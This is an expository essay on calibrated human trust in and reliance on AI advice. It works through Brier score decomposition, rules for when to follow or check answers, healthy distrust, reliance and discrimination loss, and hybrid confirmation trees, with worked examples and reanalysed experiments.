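*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) shows that calibration error and resolution can both be calculated as differences between Brier scores, using the scores in the table. A always gives the overall average, so her score equals the outcome variance. D's score is the best that C, E or F could get by recalibrating, which means replacing each level of trust with the actual accuracy of the answers at that level. Resolution is A's score minus D's, which is 0.06, and E's calibration error is E's score minus D's, which is 0.0175.

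D has the best score, but it is still well above 0. Someone who knew exactly which 25 answers were wrong would have a resolution of 0.1875. D has about a third of that, because she knows which questions are hard but not which of the hard ones the assistant got right.

E overtrusts both kinds of answer, by 11 points on average, yet she scores better than A, who is perfectly calibrated. Even F, who trusts hard answers 35 points too much, does slightly better than A. By this measure, distinguishing routine answers from hard ones helps E and F more than their overtrust hurts them. But someone who trusted routine answers completely would score worse than A if she trusted hard ones at more than about 83%. Exaggerating the difference between the two can also worsen the score. A user who trusts routine answers at 100% and hard ones at 0% would score 0.21, which is worse than A's score.

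This result holds for all "proper" scores, not only the Brier score with its squared errors. A score is proper if people get their best expected score by giving their honest estimates. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that all proper scores divide into similar parts, and that being better informed improves the resolution part. D is better informed than A in the sense that she could reproduce A's trust by averaging her own, but A couldn't reproduce D's.

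Resolution helps under any proper score, but the penalty for overtrust varies. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who is certain and wrong. E and F trust all 60 routine answers at 100%, and three of those answers are wrong, so under this score they would do infinitely worse than A. If E trusted routine answers at 99% instead, she would beat A again, with a score of 0.45 to A's 0.56 (lower is better). Whether E beats A therefore depends on how much it matters to be certain and wrong, while D beats A either way.

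C's result shows a weakness in Murphy's measure. Her resolution is 0.06, the same as D's, although she trusts the worse answers more. The formula for resolution uses the accuracy of each group but not the person's trust in it, so C gets credit for separating the better answers from the worse ones even though she mistook one group for the other. Her mistake affects only her calibration error.

This makes some sense for a weather forecaster. If it always rained when she forecast a dry day and never rained when she forecast a wet one, people could learn to reverse her forecasts, which would be very informative. Someone who knew C's habits could likewise do as well as D by treating her doubts as endorsements. But C doesn't know that she has it backwards. Murphy's resolution is therefore a misleading test of whether people trust an AI system more where it is more reliable, unless the researcher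 also checks the direction with AUC or the slope.

Small samples can also make resolution look better than it is. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the usual calculation gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve. Suppose a participant rates 100 answers at random, using ten levels of trust for ten answers each, and 75 of the answers are right. By chance, some levels will contain more right answers than others, and her measured resolution will average about 0.017, more than a quarter of D's. AUC doesn't have this bias, because random ratings give an average AUC of 0.5 however few answers there are.

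## Why the most trust is not the best trust

User D knows more about the assistant than User A does, but this helps her only if she uses it to decide which answers to follow. An AI system is more reliable in some cases than in others, and its user has an alternative, such as her own judgement, a check or another source, that is sometimes better. A user with maximal trust follows the system every time, so she does worse in those cases than she could have, and gains nothing in the others to make up for it.

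Following a system on everything can be a mistake even if the system is better than the user overall. In the example, the assistant gets 75 of 100 questions right, and the user gets 70 working alone. But on the 40 hard questions, the assistant gets 18 right and she gets 28. If she follows it on all 100, she gets 10 fewer right than if she follows it only on the other 60.

### What the six users do

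Suppose each user knows she is right 70% of the time, and follows the assistant whenever she thinks its answer is more than 70% likely to be right.

| User | Trust in routine / hard answers | Follows the assistant on | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% / 75% | Everything | 75 |
| B | 100% / 100% | Everything | 75 |
| C | 60% / 97.5% | Hard questions only | 60 |
| D | 95% / 45% | Routine questions only | 85 |
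| E | 100% / 65% | Routine questions only | 85 |
| F | 100% / 80% | Everything | 75 |

D and E accept the assistant's answers to routine questions and answer the hard ones themselves, which gives them 57 + 28 = 85 right answers. C answers the routine questions herself and accepts the assistant's answers to the hard ones. She gets 60 right, fewer than the 70 she would have got by ignoring the assistant.

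The best policy takes the better option for each kind of question:

0.6 × max(0.95, 0.70) + 0.4 × max(0.45, 0.70) = 0.85

Choosing in this way can't do worse than always following the assistant or never following it, and it does better than both whenever the assistant is stronger on some kinds of question and the user on others.

To choose well, D needs resolution to rank the answers correctly and calibration to put the cut-off in the right place. F ranks the answers exactly as D does, but she trusts hard ones at 80%, which is above the cut-off, so she gains nothing from knowing which ones are hard. E overtrusts hard answers too, but her mistake is harmless because 65% is still below the cut-off. Too little trust can also waste resolution. Someone who trusted routine answers at 65% and hard ones at 15% would rank them correctly, follow none of them and get 70.

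Calibration alone leads to no better decisions here than total trust. A is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score than B, but they make the same 100 decisions.

The cut-off is the user's own accuracy, so she also has to estimate that accuracy correctly. If D thought she was right only 40% of the time, she would follow the assistant on hard questions too and finish with 75.

Someone who knew exactly which 25 of the assistant's answers were wrong could do better than D by following the other 75 and answering those 25 herself. If she was still right 70% of the time on those, she would get 92.5 right on average. But Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, doubt that such a person would need the AI's help, and regard perfect reliance as a theoretical aim. It is more realistic to know, as D does, which kinds of question the assistant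 tends to get wrong.

### Checking and stakes

A user can also check an answer before deciding whether to follow it. This is worth doing when:

(chance the check catches an error) × (chance the answer is wrong) × (loss from an error) > cost of checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a fuller version of this rule. In their model, a worker can do a task themselves, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and verify the result. A worker who finds an error must spend time redoing the task and may still get it wrong. The loss in the rule should therefore be the amount that catching the error would actually save.

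Suppose D has no answers of her own this time but can look things up. Each check takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors. A missed error wastes 30 minutes in low-stakes work and 300 minutes in high-stakes work.

| Kind of answer | D's trust | Value of a check, low stakes | Value of a check, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 1.2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Hard | 45% | 13.2 minutes | 132 minutes |

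D should check only the hard answers when the stakes are low, and every answer when the stakes are high. Her trust is the same in both situations. A researcher who counted the answers she accepted unchecked would see the number fall from 60 to 0, and might wrongly conclude that she had lost trust in the assistant.

*PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, separates trust from acceptance. Its simulated users accept, verify or discard each item depending on their trust, their remaining effort and the stakes, which range from 0.20 for "explain like I'm five" questions to 0.95 for medicine. When the stakes are set to zero, they accept everything.

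The rule doesn't help someone who trusts the assistant completely. B thinks an error is impossible, so she sees no value in checking, however high the stakes. E has the same problem with routine answers, which she trusts at 100%. Her overtrust did no harm when she was choosing between the assistant's answers and her own, but it does here. In high-stakes work, checking all 60 routine answers would take 240 minutes and catch an average of 2.4 of the 3 errors, saving 720 minutes. By not checking, E loses a net average of 8 hours.

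Overtrust can waste more time than undertrust. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who looks for an error in an AI's draft until further looking isn't worth the time. In the worked example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if the worker misses it. When drafts are wrong fairly often, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but, after counting missed errors, loses 33.5 minutes overall. A worker who overestimates it by a factor of ten loses only 7 minutes. Lijo advises erring "in the paranoid direction".

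That advice depends on the worker being able to check. In the 100-question example, she can only choose between the assistant's answer and her own. Compared with D's policy, she gets 15 fewer questions right if she never follows the assistant and 10 fewer if she always does.

Lijo also tested the effect of overtrust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs for wrong figures. The true error rate was 30%. When the prompt gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, no finished brief contained one. The prompt also stated the costs of checking and of missing an error, so the reviewer may have just calculated whether checking was worthwhile, and people may behave differently.

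Similarly, consultants who used GPT-4 for a task it handled badly were faster but more often wrong than those who worked without it. Lijo points out that they may have trusted the model too much, or cared too little about the result to check it.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, when there is time for only a fixed number of checks and each takes equal effort, it is best to start with the check that reduces error most and work down. If D could check only 40 answers, she would choose the hard ones and catch 17.6 of their 22 errors on average. A would have to choose at random and would catch 8, while C would check routine answers and catch 1.6. E and F would do as well as D, because calibration doesn't matter when the number of checks is already fixed.

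A check may fail on the answers most likely to be wrong, so those answers are not always the best ones to check. The alarm on the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot failed in this way.

Checks can also come too early. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain of AI agents in which a check catches errors from an earlier step. If most errors arise in the step after the check, even a perfect check has limited value.

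### When it is right to follow everything

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. For example, if the assistant got 80% of the hard questions right, it would be better than the user at both kinds of question, and she would do best to follow it on everything unless she could easily check its answers.

Always following the assistant is also right for someone who can't tell the cases apart and can't check. A is in this position, so she can either follow the assistant and get 75 or ignore it and get 70. B also always follows it, but A has a better reason. If the assistant's reliability fell to 65% and A found out, she would go back to using her own judgement, while B would keep following the assistant if she stayed certain that it was always right.

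Anthropic draws this distinction in its constitution for Claude, a document that describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. The constitution says that people can appropriately depend on a source they can't easily verify, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but only if the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to how reliable it is.

A user who is only slightly able to tell routine questions from hard ones may do better to follow the assistant on all of them. Suppose she correctly identifies a question as routine or hard with probability p, and follows the assistant only on questions she thinks are routine. Her expected number of right answers is 60 + 25p. D, with p = 1, gets 85. Someone who guesses, with p = 0.5, gets 72.5, which is less than the 75 she would get by following the assistant on everything. Being selective helps only if she identifies the kind of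 question correctly more than 60% of the time.

Many people may fall short of the equivalent threshold in real work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of experiments which found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where the AI was better, its users could have improved their results by accepting all of its output.

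Errors may be too rare or too minor to be worth looking for. In Lijo's worked example, checking isn't worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. But establishing with 95% confidence that the error rate is this low requires checking 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors.

Lijo's experiment included a case where checking was probably unnecessary. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, wrote 140 briefs without an error. A reviewer checked every line of 20 of them and corrected nothing. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. The 140 clean briefs put the error rate below 2.1%. At the stakes in the experiment, a full check was worthwhile only if the rate was above 4.5%. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 independent briefs would be.

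### The objection from more capable AI

One objection is that the need for selective trust may be temporary if AI keeps improving. The example partly supports this. If the assistant's reliability on hard questions rose from 45% to 65%, following all its answers would give 83 right answers, while following only those to routine questions would still give 85. The benefit of being selective would fall from 10 answers to 2, and it would disappear at 70%.

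Checking can remain worthwhile even as an AI system becomes more reliable, because the value of a check depends on the harm an error does as well as the error rate. If errors become ten times rarer but people start using the system for work in which each error does ten times as much harm, a check is as valuable as before.

Better AI may not reduce the errors that get through. In Lijo's model, a well-calibrated worker checks each draft until the remaining chance of an error is 0.85%, whether the AI's initial error rate was 30% or 3%. Improving the AI saves the worker time, but it doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%. This result holds only approximately under other assumptions about how people find errors.

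A better AI can even make the finished work worse. In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, a worker does a task correctly 75% of the time and an AI does so 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker. Suppose that doing the task herself takes effort worth 1 point to her, and that she is bad at checking the AI's work. Delegating would lose her 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 points in expected success, which is more than the effort it would save, so she does the task herself. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses her only 0.7 points, so she hands the task over and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

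This worker doesn't overtrust the AI, since she knows it is worse than she is. She delegates the task anyway, but her employer has more at stake and would prefer that she do it herself. Better-calibrated trust therefore wouldn't solve the problem, but a more capable AI would, because delegating would improve the results once the AI succeeded more than 75% of the time.

Fewer errors also make it harder for users to notice when a system has changed, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers found. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm the steps an AI agent takes. According to the paper, as agents improve, checking becomes less useful for catching errors and more useful for keeping trust calibrated. By checking occasionally, a user learns whether the agent is still as reliable as she thinks.

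The objection is therefore right about tasks where the system performs better than its user in every kind of case and the effort of checking outweighs its benefit. But AI systems improve unevenly across tasks, and a user who trusts everything completely cannot tell which tasks meet these conditions.

### Healthy distrust

Peters and Visser (2023) point out in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that correcting excessive trust by simply lowering trust would reduce reliance everywhere, when people should rely less only where relying would be wrong. Lowering D's trust by 30 points would stop her from following any of the assistant's answers, including the 57 good ones on routine questions.

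Their solution is to treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, an idea from research on organisations by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998). On a single scale, more distrust means less trust, but with two scales someone can have plenty of both and use a system confidently while watching for signs of trouble. An officer with both on the *Royal Majesty* would have steered by GPS and kept comparing its position with Loran-C's.

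In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that people can have reason to distrust the way an organisation uses an AI system, as well as the system itself. For example, an insurance company might use AI to estimate a customer's risk of illness and set her premium. Even if independent agencies had certified the system, she would have reason to distrust it, because the company makes more money if the system overestimates her risk. They also argue that distrust can protect people's autonomy, and that human overseers need some of it because they won't step in unless they expect that the system might fail.

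The insurance case is a good reason not to judge trust by reliability alone, but it may not require distrust as a new concept. An accurate score that raises the customer's premium doesn't help her achieve her own goals, so low trust is already appropriate by Lee and See's definition. The concept is more useful for the overseer, who needs to look actively for failures as well as judge correctly how common they are.

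Paaßen and colleagues consider several objections to healthy distrust. One is that it could delay useful systems, particularly since their definition includes hesitation that people can't fully explain. They reply that past discrimination, surveillance and data theft justify the delay for many current uses of AI, and that it gives people time to learn about a system and decide whether they want it. They also accept that distrust needs a basis, such as experience of making the diagnosis an AI now makes, and that many people lack one. Others can't act on their distrust because their employer or a welfare office requires them to use the system. They acknowledge that such cases may need regulation or changes to institutions, so healthy distrust is at best a partial remedy.

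There is little evidence so far that asking people to be distrustful helps them. Peters and Scharlau, who had each co-written one of the papers in favour of distrust, tested this in four experiments with 131 people in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025). Participants classified images alone, then again with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to 45% and recovered. The researchers told one group that the AI was good at the task and that they should use its advice. They told the other group to use the advice but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

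The cautious group's d-prime rose by an average of 0.85, slightly less than the other group's 0.89. Correct advice helped the cautious group less, and wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. Both groups were already selective, accepting about 85% of correct advice and 45% of wrong advice. The instruction gave the cautious group no new way to tell correct advice from wrong advice, so it is not surprising that they didn't become more selective.

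Errors may not attract attention by themselves either. In a later experiment, Peters and colleagues found that people paid no more attention to images with wrong labels than to images with correct ones.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified samples of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of sample. Participants warned that the AI could make mistakes did only slightly better on that type at first, misclassifying 32% of samples compared with 35% for those who weren't warned. In the second phase, which tested whether people had picked up the AI's mistakes, the error rates were 15% and 24%. The warning did little to stop people following the AI's advice, but it may have made them less likely to pick up its errors.

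Any test of healthy distrust needs to count the correct answers people reject as well as the errors they catch. Peh and colleagues make this point about testing how well employees work with AI. Someone who changes every statement an AI writes will catch all of its errors, but will also spoil everything it got right.

### Whether trust should be the goal

Benk and Sokol argue that even well-calibrated trust is too narrow a goal. They want people and AI systems to work out together what a decision involves, and think that focusing on trust hinders this by reducing the user's role to accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

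Benk and Sokol's hiker in the fog could follow the tool or ignore it, but she could also wait for the fog to clear, climb higher, turn back or ask someone with more experience. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999) use the term "second-order decisions" for choices about how to decide, such as adopting a rule, taking small steps or delegating. Following an AI's recommendation is a form of delegating. Calibrated trust can help the hiker judge whether the tool is a good delegate, but she may not need a delegate at all. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to help people choose a strategy and clarify their goals, as well as recommend an option.

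Guo and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical account of reliance that compares people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of each outcome. Benk and Sokol argue that such an account is not enough, because it works only once someone has settled the options and goals, which is often the difficult part. They would judge a decision by how well the person made it rather than by how it turned out, but they admit that most people would find it absurd to call a hiker's choice successful after she injured her head.

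Despite the title of their paper, Benk and Sokol don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and their argument doesn't support maximal trust. The more alternatives the hiker has, the more likely one of them is better than following the tool. She can also trust the tool about some things and not others. She could have believed it about which path was shorter but decided for herself whether that path was safer in a storm.

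## Which costs more: the wrong level of reliance or the wrong cases

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition can produce contradictory diagnoses of the same experiment.

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right about 75 of them. She accepts 60 of the 75 right answers and rejects 5 of the 25 wrong ones, so she gets 65 questions right. She would have got 75 right by accepting every answer, which suggests that she relied on the AI too little. But 20 of her 35 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which points to too much reliance. Guo and colleagues describe the same conflict in real studies, where people with AI advice do worse than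 the AI alone, yet researchers trace most of the loss to wrong advice that people accepted.

This definition would count User D as over-reliant on the assistant for the 5% of routine questions it gets wrong, although she couldn't have known which they were. It also treats all mistakes alike, whether the AI was slightly or much less likely than the person to be right.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the further problem that a person may agree with the AI without relying on its advice. Someone who is right 70% of the time and never looks at the advice will still appear to accept about 70% of the right advice and reject about 70% of the wrong advice.

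### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues avoid the overlap problem by counting only disagreements. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. They then compare her score with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve by choosing between the same two answers, the person's and the AI's. This takes three reference points:

- The rational baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
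- The rational benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when she can look at each case and at both answers before choosing. Her reliance level is the appropriate one.
- The mis-reliant rational benchmark is the best score she could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. She ranks the disagreements by how much likelier the AI is than the person to be right, and follows the AI from the top of the list until she has used up her quota.

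The gap between the ideal score and the real one then splits in two:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Each loss is divided by the most that anyone could gain by combining the person and the AI, so a loss of 1 equals that entire gain.

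In the example of the assistant with 60 routine and 40 hard questions, suppose that every question is yes-or-no and that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. On average, they will agree on 60 questions and disagree on 40, of which about 19 are routine and about 21 are hard. The baseline is 75 right answers and the benchmark is 85. The table adds a user, G, who follows the assistant in a random 48% of disagreements.

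| User | Follows the assistant on | Reliance level | Right answers | Best possible at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything | 100% | 75 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Hard questions | 52% | 60 | 84.2 | 0.08 | 2.42 |
| D | Routine questions | 48% | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| G | A random selection | 48% | 72.4 | 85 | 0 | 1.26 |

C follows the assistant almost exactly as often as D does, but gets 25 fewer answers right. A study that measured only C's reliance level would find almost nothing wrong.

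A can't tell good answers from bad ones, yet she has no discrimination loss, because she follows the assistant on everything and there is only one way to do that. If someone persuaded her to cut her reliance to the appropriate 48% and she did so at random, she would match G. Her reliance loss would disappear, but she would get 2.6 fewer answers right. We can therefore use the split to see where a person lost points at her current level of reliance, but not to predict what she would gain by changing it. Guo and colleagues accept that, in practice, reducing one loss will probably affect the other.

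### Three experiments reanalysed

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested people with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but in almost all of them the AI would have done even better alone. In one of the paper's experiments, about 100 participants per condition answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 65% of these right, and people in a pilot study got 67%.

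Participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score got about 20% more questions right than participants working alone, and they also did better than the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. Explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations had increased "blind trust rather than appropriate reliance".

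When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants had followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But this lowered their scores very little. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI just as often would have scored almost as well as one who was free to choose. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, so persuading participants to trust the AI less would have addressed only the smaller problem. Participants beat both the AI and unaided people, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

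Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail. A follow-up by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, offers some support. They used SHAP, a common technique that shows how much each feature of a case contributed to the AI's prediction, and added an explanation of which features carried information missing from the person's own judgement. People who saw both explanations reduced their errors more than people who saw only SHAP.

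The type of explanation also seems to matter for law school questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered more accurately and recovered better from AI errors with explanations from a large language model than with expert-written ones, the type Bansal and colleagues had used for these questions. On abstract visual puzzles, though, the language model's explanations were no better than showing the answer alone.

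How much people relied on the AI mattered far more than which cases they relied on it for in an experiment by Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Participants, 80 in each condition, read 20 reviews of Chicago hotels and judged whether each was genuine or deceptive. Those working alone were right 51.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while a simple text classifier was right 87% of the time.

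| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The AI's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar example reviews | 69.7% |
| The prediction, with the most influential words shaded | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

Participants who saw the shaded words followed 78.7% of the AI's predictions and scored 72.5%. They would have scored 71.2% if their choice of which predictions to follow had been unrelated to which were right, so their choices added about one point. Following every prediction would have raised their score by nearly 15 points.

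Choosing the cases better couldn't have closed that gap. Someone close to guessing already agrees with the AI on about half the reviews, so following it on 78.7% overall means deferring to it in only about 57% of disagreements. Even if these participants had deferred only when the AI was right, they would have gotten about 79% of reviews right. In Guo and colleagues' estimates, always following the AI beat participants in every condition, and it also beat an ideal decision-maker limited to following the AI as often as participants did. Without that limit, the ideal decision-maker scored only marginally higher than the AI. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was badly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than apart.

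When the AI is this much better than its users, almost anything that makes them follow it more will improve their results. Lai and Tan found that shading words at random also made participants follow the predictions more often, though the shading gave no information about whether a prediction was right. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might mistake the random shading for a useful explanation.

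Guo and colleagues also found that the accuracy statement and the shaded words led to similar reliance loss, but that the accuracy statement led to less discrimination loss. This is surprising, because a single figure for all the reviews can't show which predictions are wrong. Perhaps participants who knew that the AI was usually right overruled it only when they felt sure of themselves.

The third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw an algorithm's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. The original analysis found no clear difference between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that answering first brought people closer to the appropriate level of reliance but slightly increased discrimination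 loss. Having people answer first may therefore improve how often they follow an AI without helping them choose the right cases in which to follow it.

These reanalyses depend on estimates of how well an ideal decision-maker could do. When every case is different, the data can't show how often the AI and the person would be right in cases just like a given one. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this ideal performance by treating each case's outcome as inevitable, which gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper limit, which probably exaggerates how much better real people could have chosen, but the lower limit led to the same conclusions.

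The method also requires knowing what each person would have answered without the AI. Bansal and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer together with the question, so unaided answers have to come from a separate group. Discrimination loss can arise because a person misjudges either the AI's chance of being right or her own, and the method doesn't separate these two causes.

The tasks were small, most participants were crowdworkers, and the AI systems were far weaker than current ones. A current model would probably get well over 65% of the law school questions right, and whether the wrong level of reliance matters more than relying in the wrong cases depends heavily on how much better the AI is than its user.

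### When the level matters

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula that makes this dependence clear. They apply signal detection theory, the source of d-prime, to disagreements between a person and an AI. The hit rate, HR, is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when it is right and hers is wrong. The false alarm rate, FAR, is how often she switches when the AI is wrong and she is right. If the person is right with probability p_H, the AI is right with probability p_AI, and their errors are independent, then their joint accuracy is:

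p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers those where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and the third covers those where she is wrong and accepts right advice. D's hit rate of 76% and false alarm rate of 12% give 0.525 + 0.154 + 0.171 = 0.85, the same 85 right answers as before.

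Now suppose a person becomes more willing to follow the AI without getting any better at choosing when, so that both rates rise by the same amount, x. The formula simplifies, and her accuracy changes by:

x × (p_AI − p_H)

The gain from extra reliance of this kind is proportional to the difference in accuracy between the AI and the person. In the hotel experiment, the AI was about 36 points more accurate, so raising both rates by 10 points would have added about 3.6 points of accuracy. With the law school questions, where the AI was 2 points worse than people, the same change would have lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points. Raising only the hit rate by 10 points would have added about 4.3 points in the hotel experiment and 2.1 points with the law school questions. This helps explain why Guo and colleagues found such different results in the two experiments. How often a person follows the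 AI hardly matters when the two are about equally accurate, provided she follows it in the right cases. But if the AI is much more accurate, following it too rarely lowers accuracy a lot, however well she chooses the cases.

The formula also shows how hard it can be to improve on a much better AI. To beat the AI, a person must correct more errors than she introduces by overruling it when it is right. In the hotel experiment, someone who never accepted wrong advice would still have needed to accept about 84% of the right advice she disagreed with just to match the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives similar conditions without assuming how people reach their decisions. It also reports a "dominance trap" in seven clinical case studies, in which a large advantage for the AI can make people less likely to correct its errors.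 More reliance may then improve the average result while making the person less useful as a check.

Berger and colleagues estimated the two rates from ten datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The datasets include skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy, deepfake detection, political headlines, the hotel and re-arrest experiments, and two other tasks from Bansal and colleagues. On average, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong, so they mostly stuck to their first answer either way. These averages correspond to a d-prime of only about 0.4.

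People in these datasets therefore followed the AI too rarely and distinguished poorly between its right and wrong answers. The more important problem varied between tasks. Berger and colleagues calculate that simply taking more advice would have made a large difference in the hotel experiment. In a book-review task, where people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, changing the level of reliance would have helped little.

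In six of the ten datasets, the researchers could observe whether the same person changed her answer. In the other four, they had to infer the rates by comparing people who received advice with a separate group who didn't, so the 34% and 80% are partly inferred.

### Separate judgements instead of advice

If people are poor at deciding when to take advice, one alternative is not to give them any. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

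In the 100-question example, the first person and the assistant agree on 60 questions and get 52.5 of them right. A second person who is also right 70% of the time would decide the other 40 and get 28 right, for a total of 80.5. Someone who received the assistant's answers as advice would get about 74 right, given the average hit and false alarm rates from the ten datasets. D would still do better than the tree, getting 85 right without a second person.

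Berger and colleagues tested the method by combining the AI's answers in each dataset with those of every possible pair of people who had worked without advice. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than giving advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and in some datasets it was too small or uncertain to mean much.

The tree did better because the second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice as often as people switched to correct advice. But the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of the disagreements where it was wrong, compared with 80% for people receiving advice. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, the gains outweighed the losses. Because the tree let through more of the AI's errors, it could be the worse choice where those errors are much more serious than the person's.

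The hybrid confirmation tree also needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so part of its advantage comes from extra human work. In an earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people and required 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

The method depends on people being reasonably good at the task. A further comparison had the AI also explain its advice or state its accuracy, and the tree did better in 11 of 16 conditions and worse in three. All three were in the hotel experiment, where asking a second person to break the tie was little better than tossing a coin.

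Choosing between a person and an AI is still difficult with newer models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people, voting without AI help, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Always following Sonnet instead of the people would gain only 2.8 points, while always choosing whichever was right would raise accuracy to 78%. The researchers chose tasks that AI found difficult, so the possible gain is probably smaller in ordinary use.

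Showing people the AI's suggestions did not achieve this gain. In one condition, participants saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a reason for each. Their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but it rose by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet got right when working alone and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the changes. Still, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Showing people an AI's two best answers helped considerably where the AI was right and made no meaningful difference where it was wrong.

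Keeping the judgements separate wasn't enough either. Shi and colleagues tested automatic selection between human and AI answers across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. When the human and AI disagreed, the confirmation tree brought in another person's judgement, whereas these rules relied on signals such as the AI's confidence, which weren't accurate enough to identify the right answer.

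## How accuracy figures, warnings and experience set overall trust

If the company behind the assistant printed "75% accurate" under every answer, User B, who trusts everything at 100%, could lower her trust to 75% and be as well calibrated as A. She would still follow the assistant on all 100 questions and get 75 right, because the same figure under every answer gives her no reason to trust one more than another.

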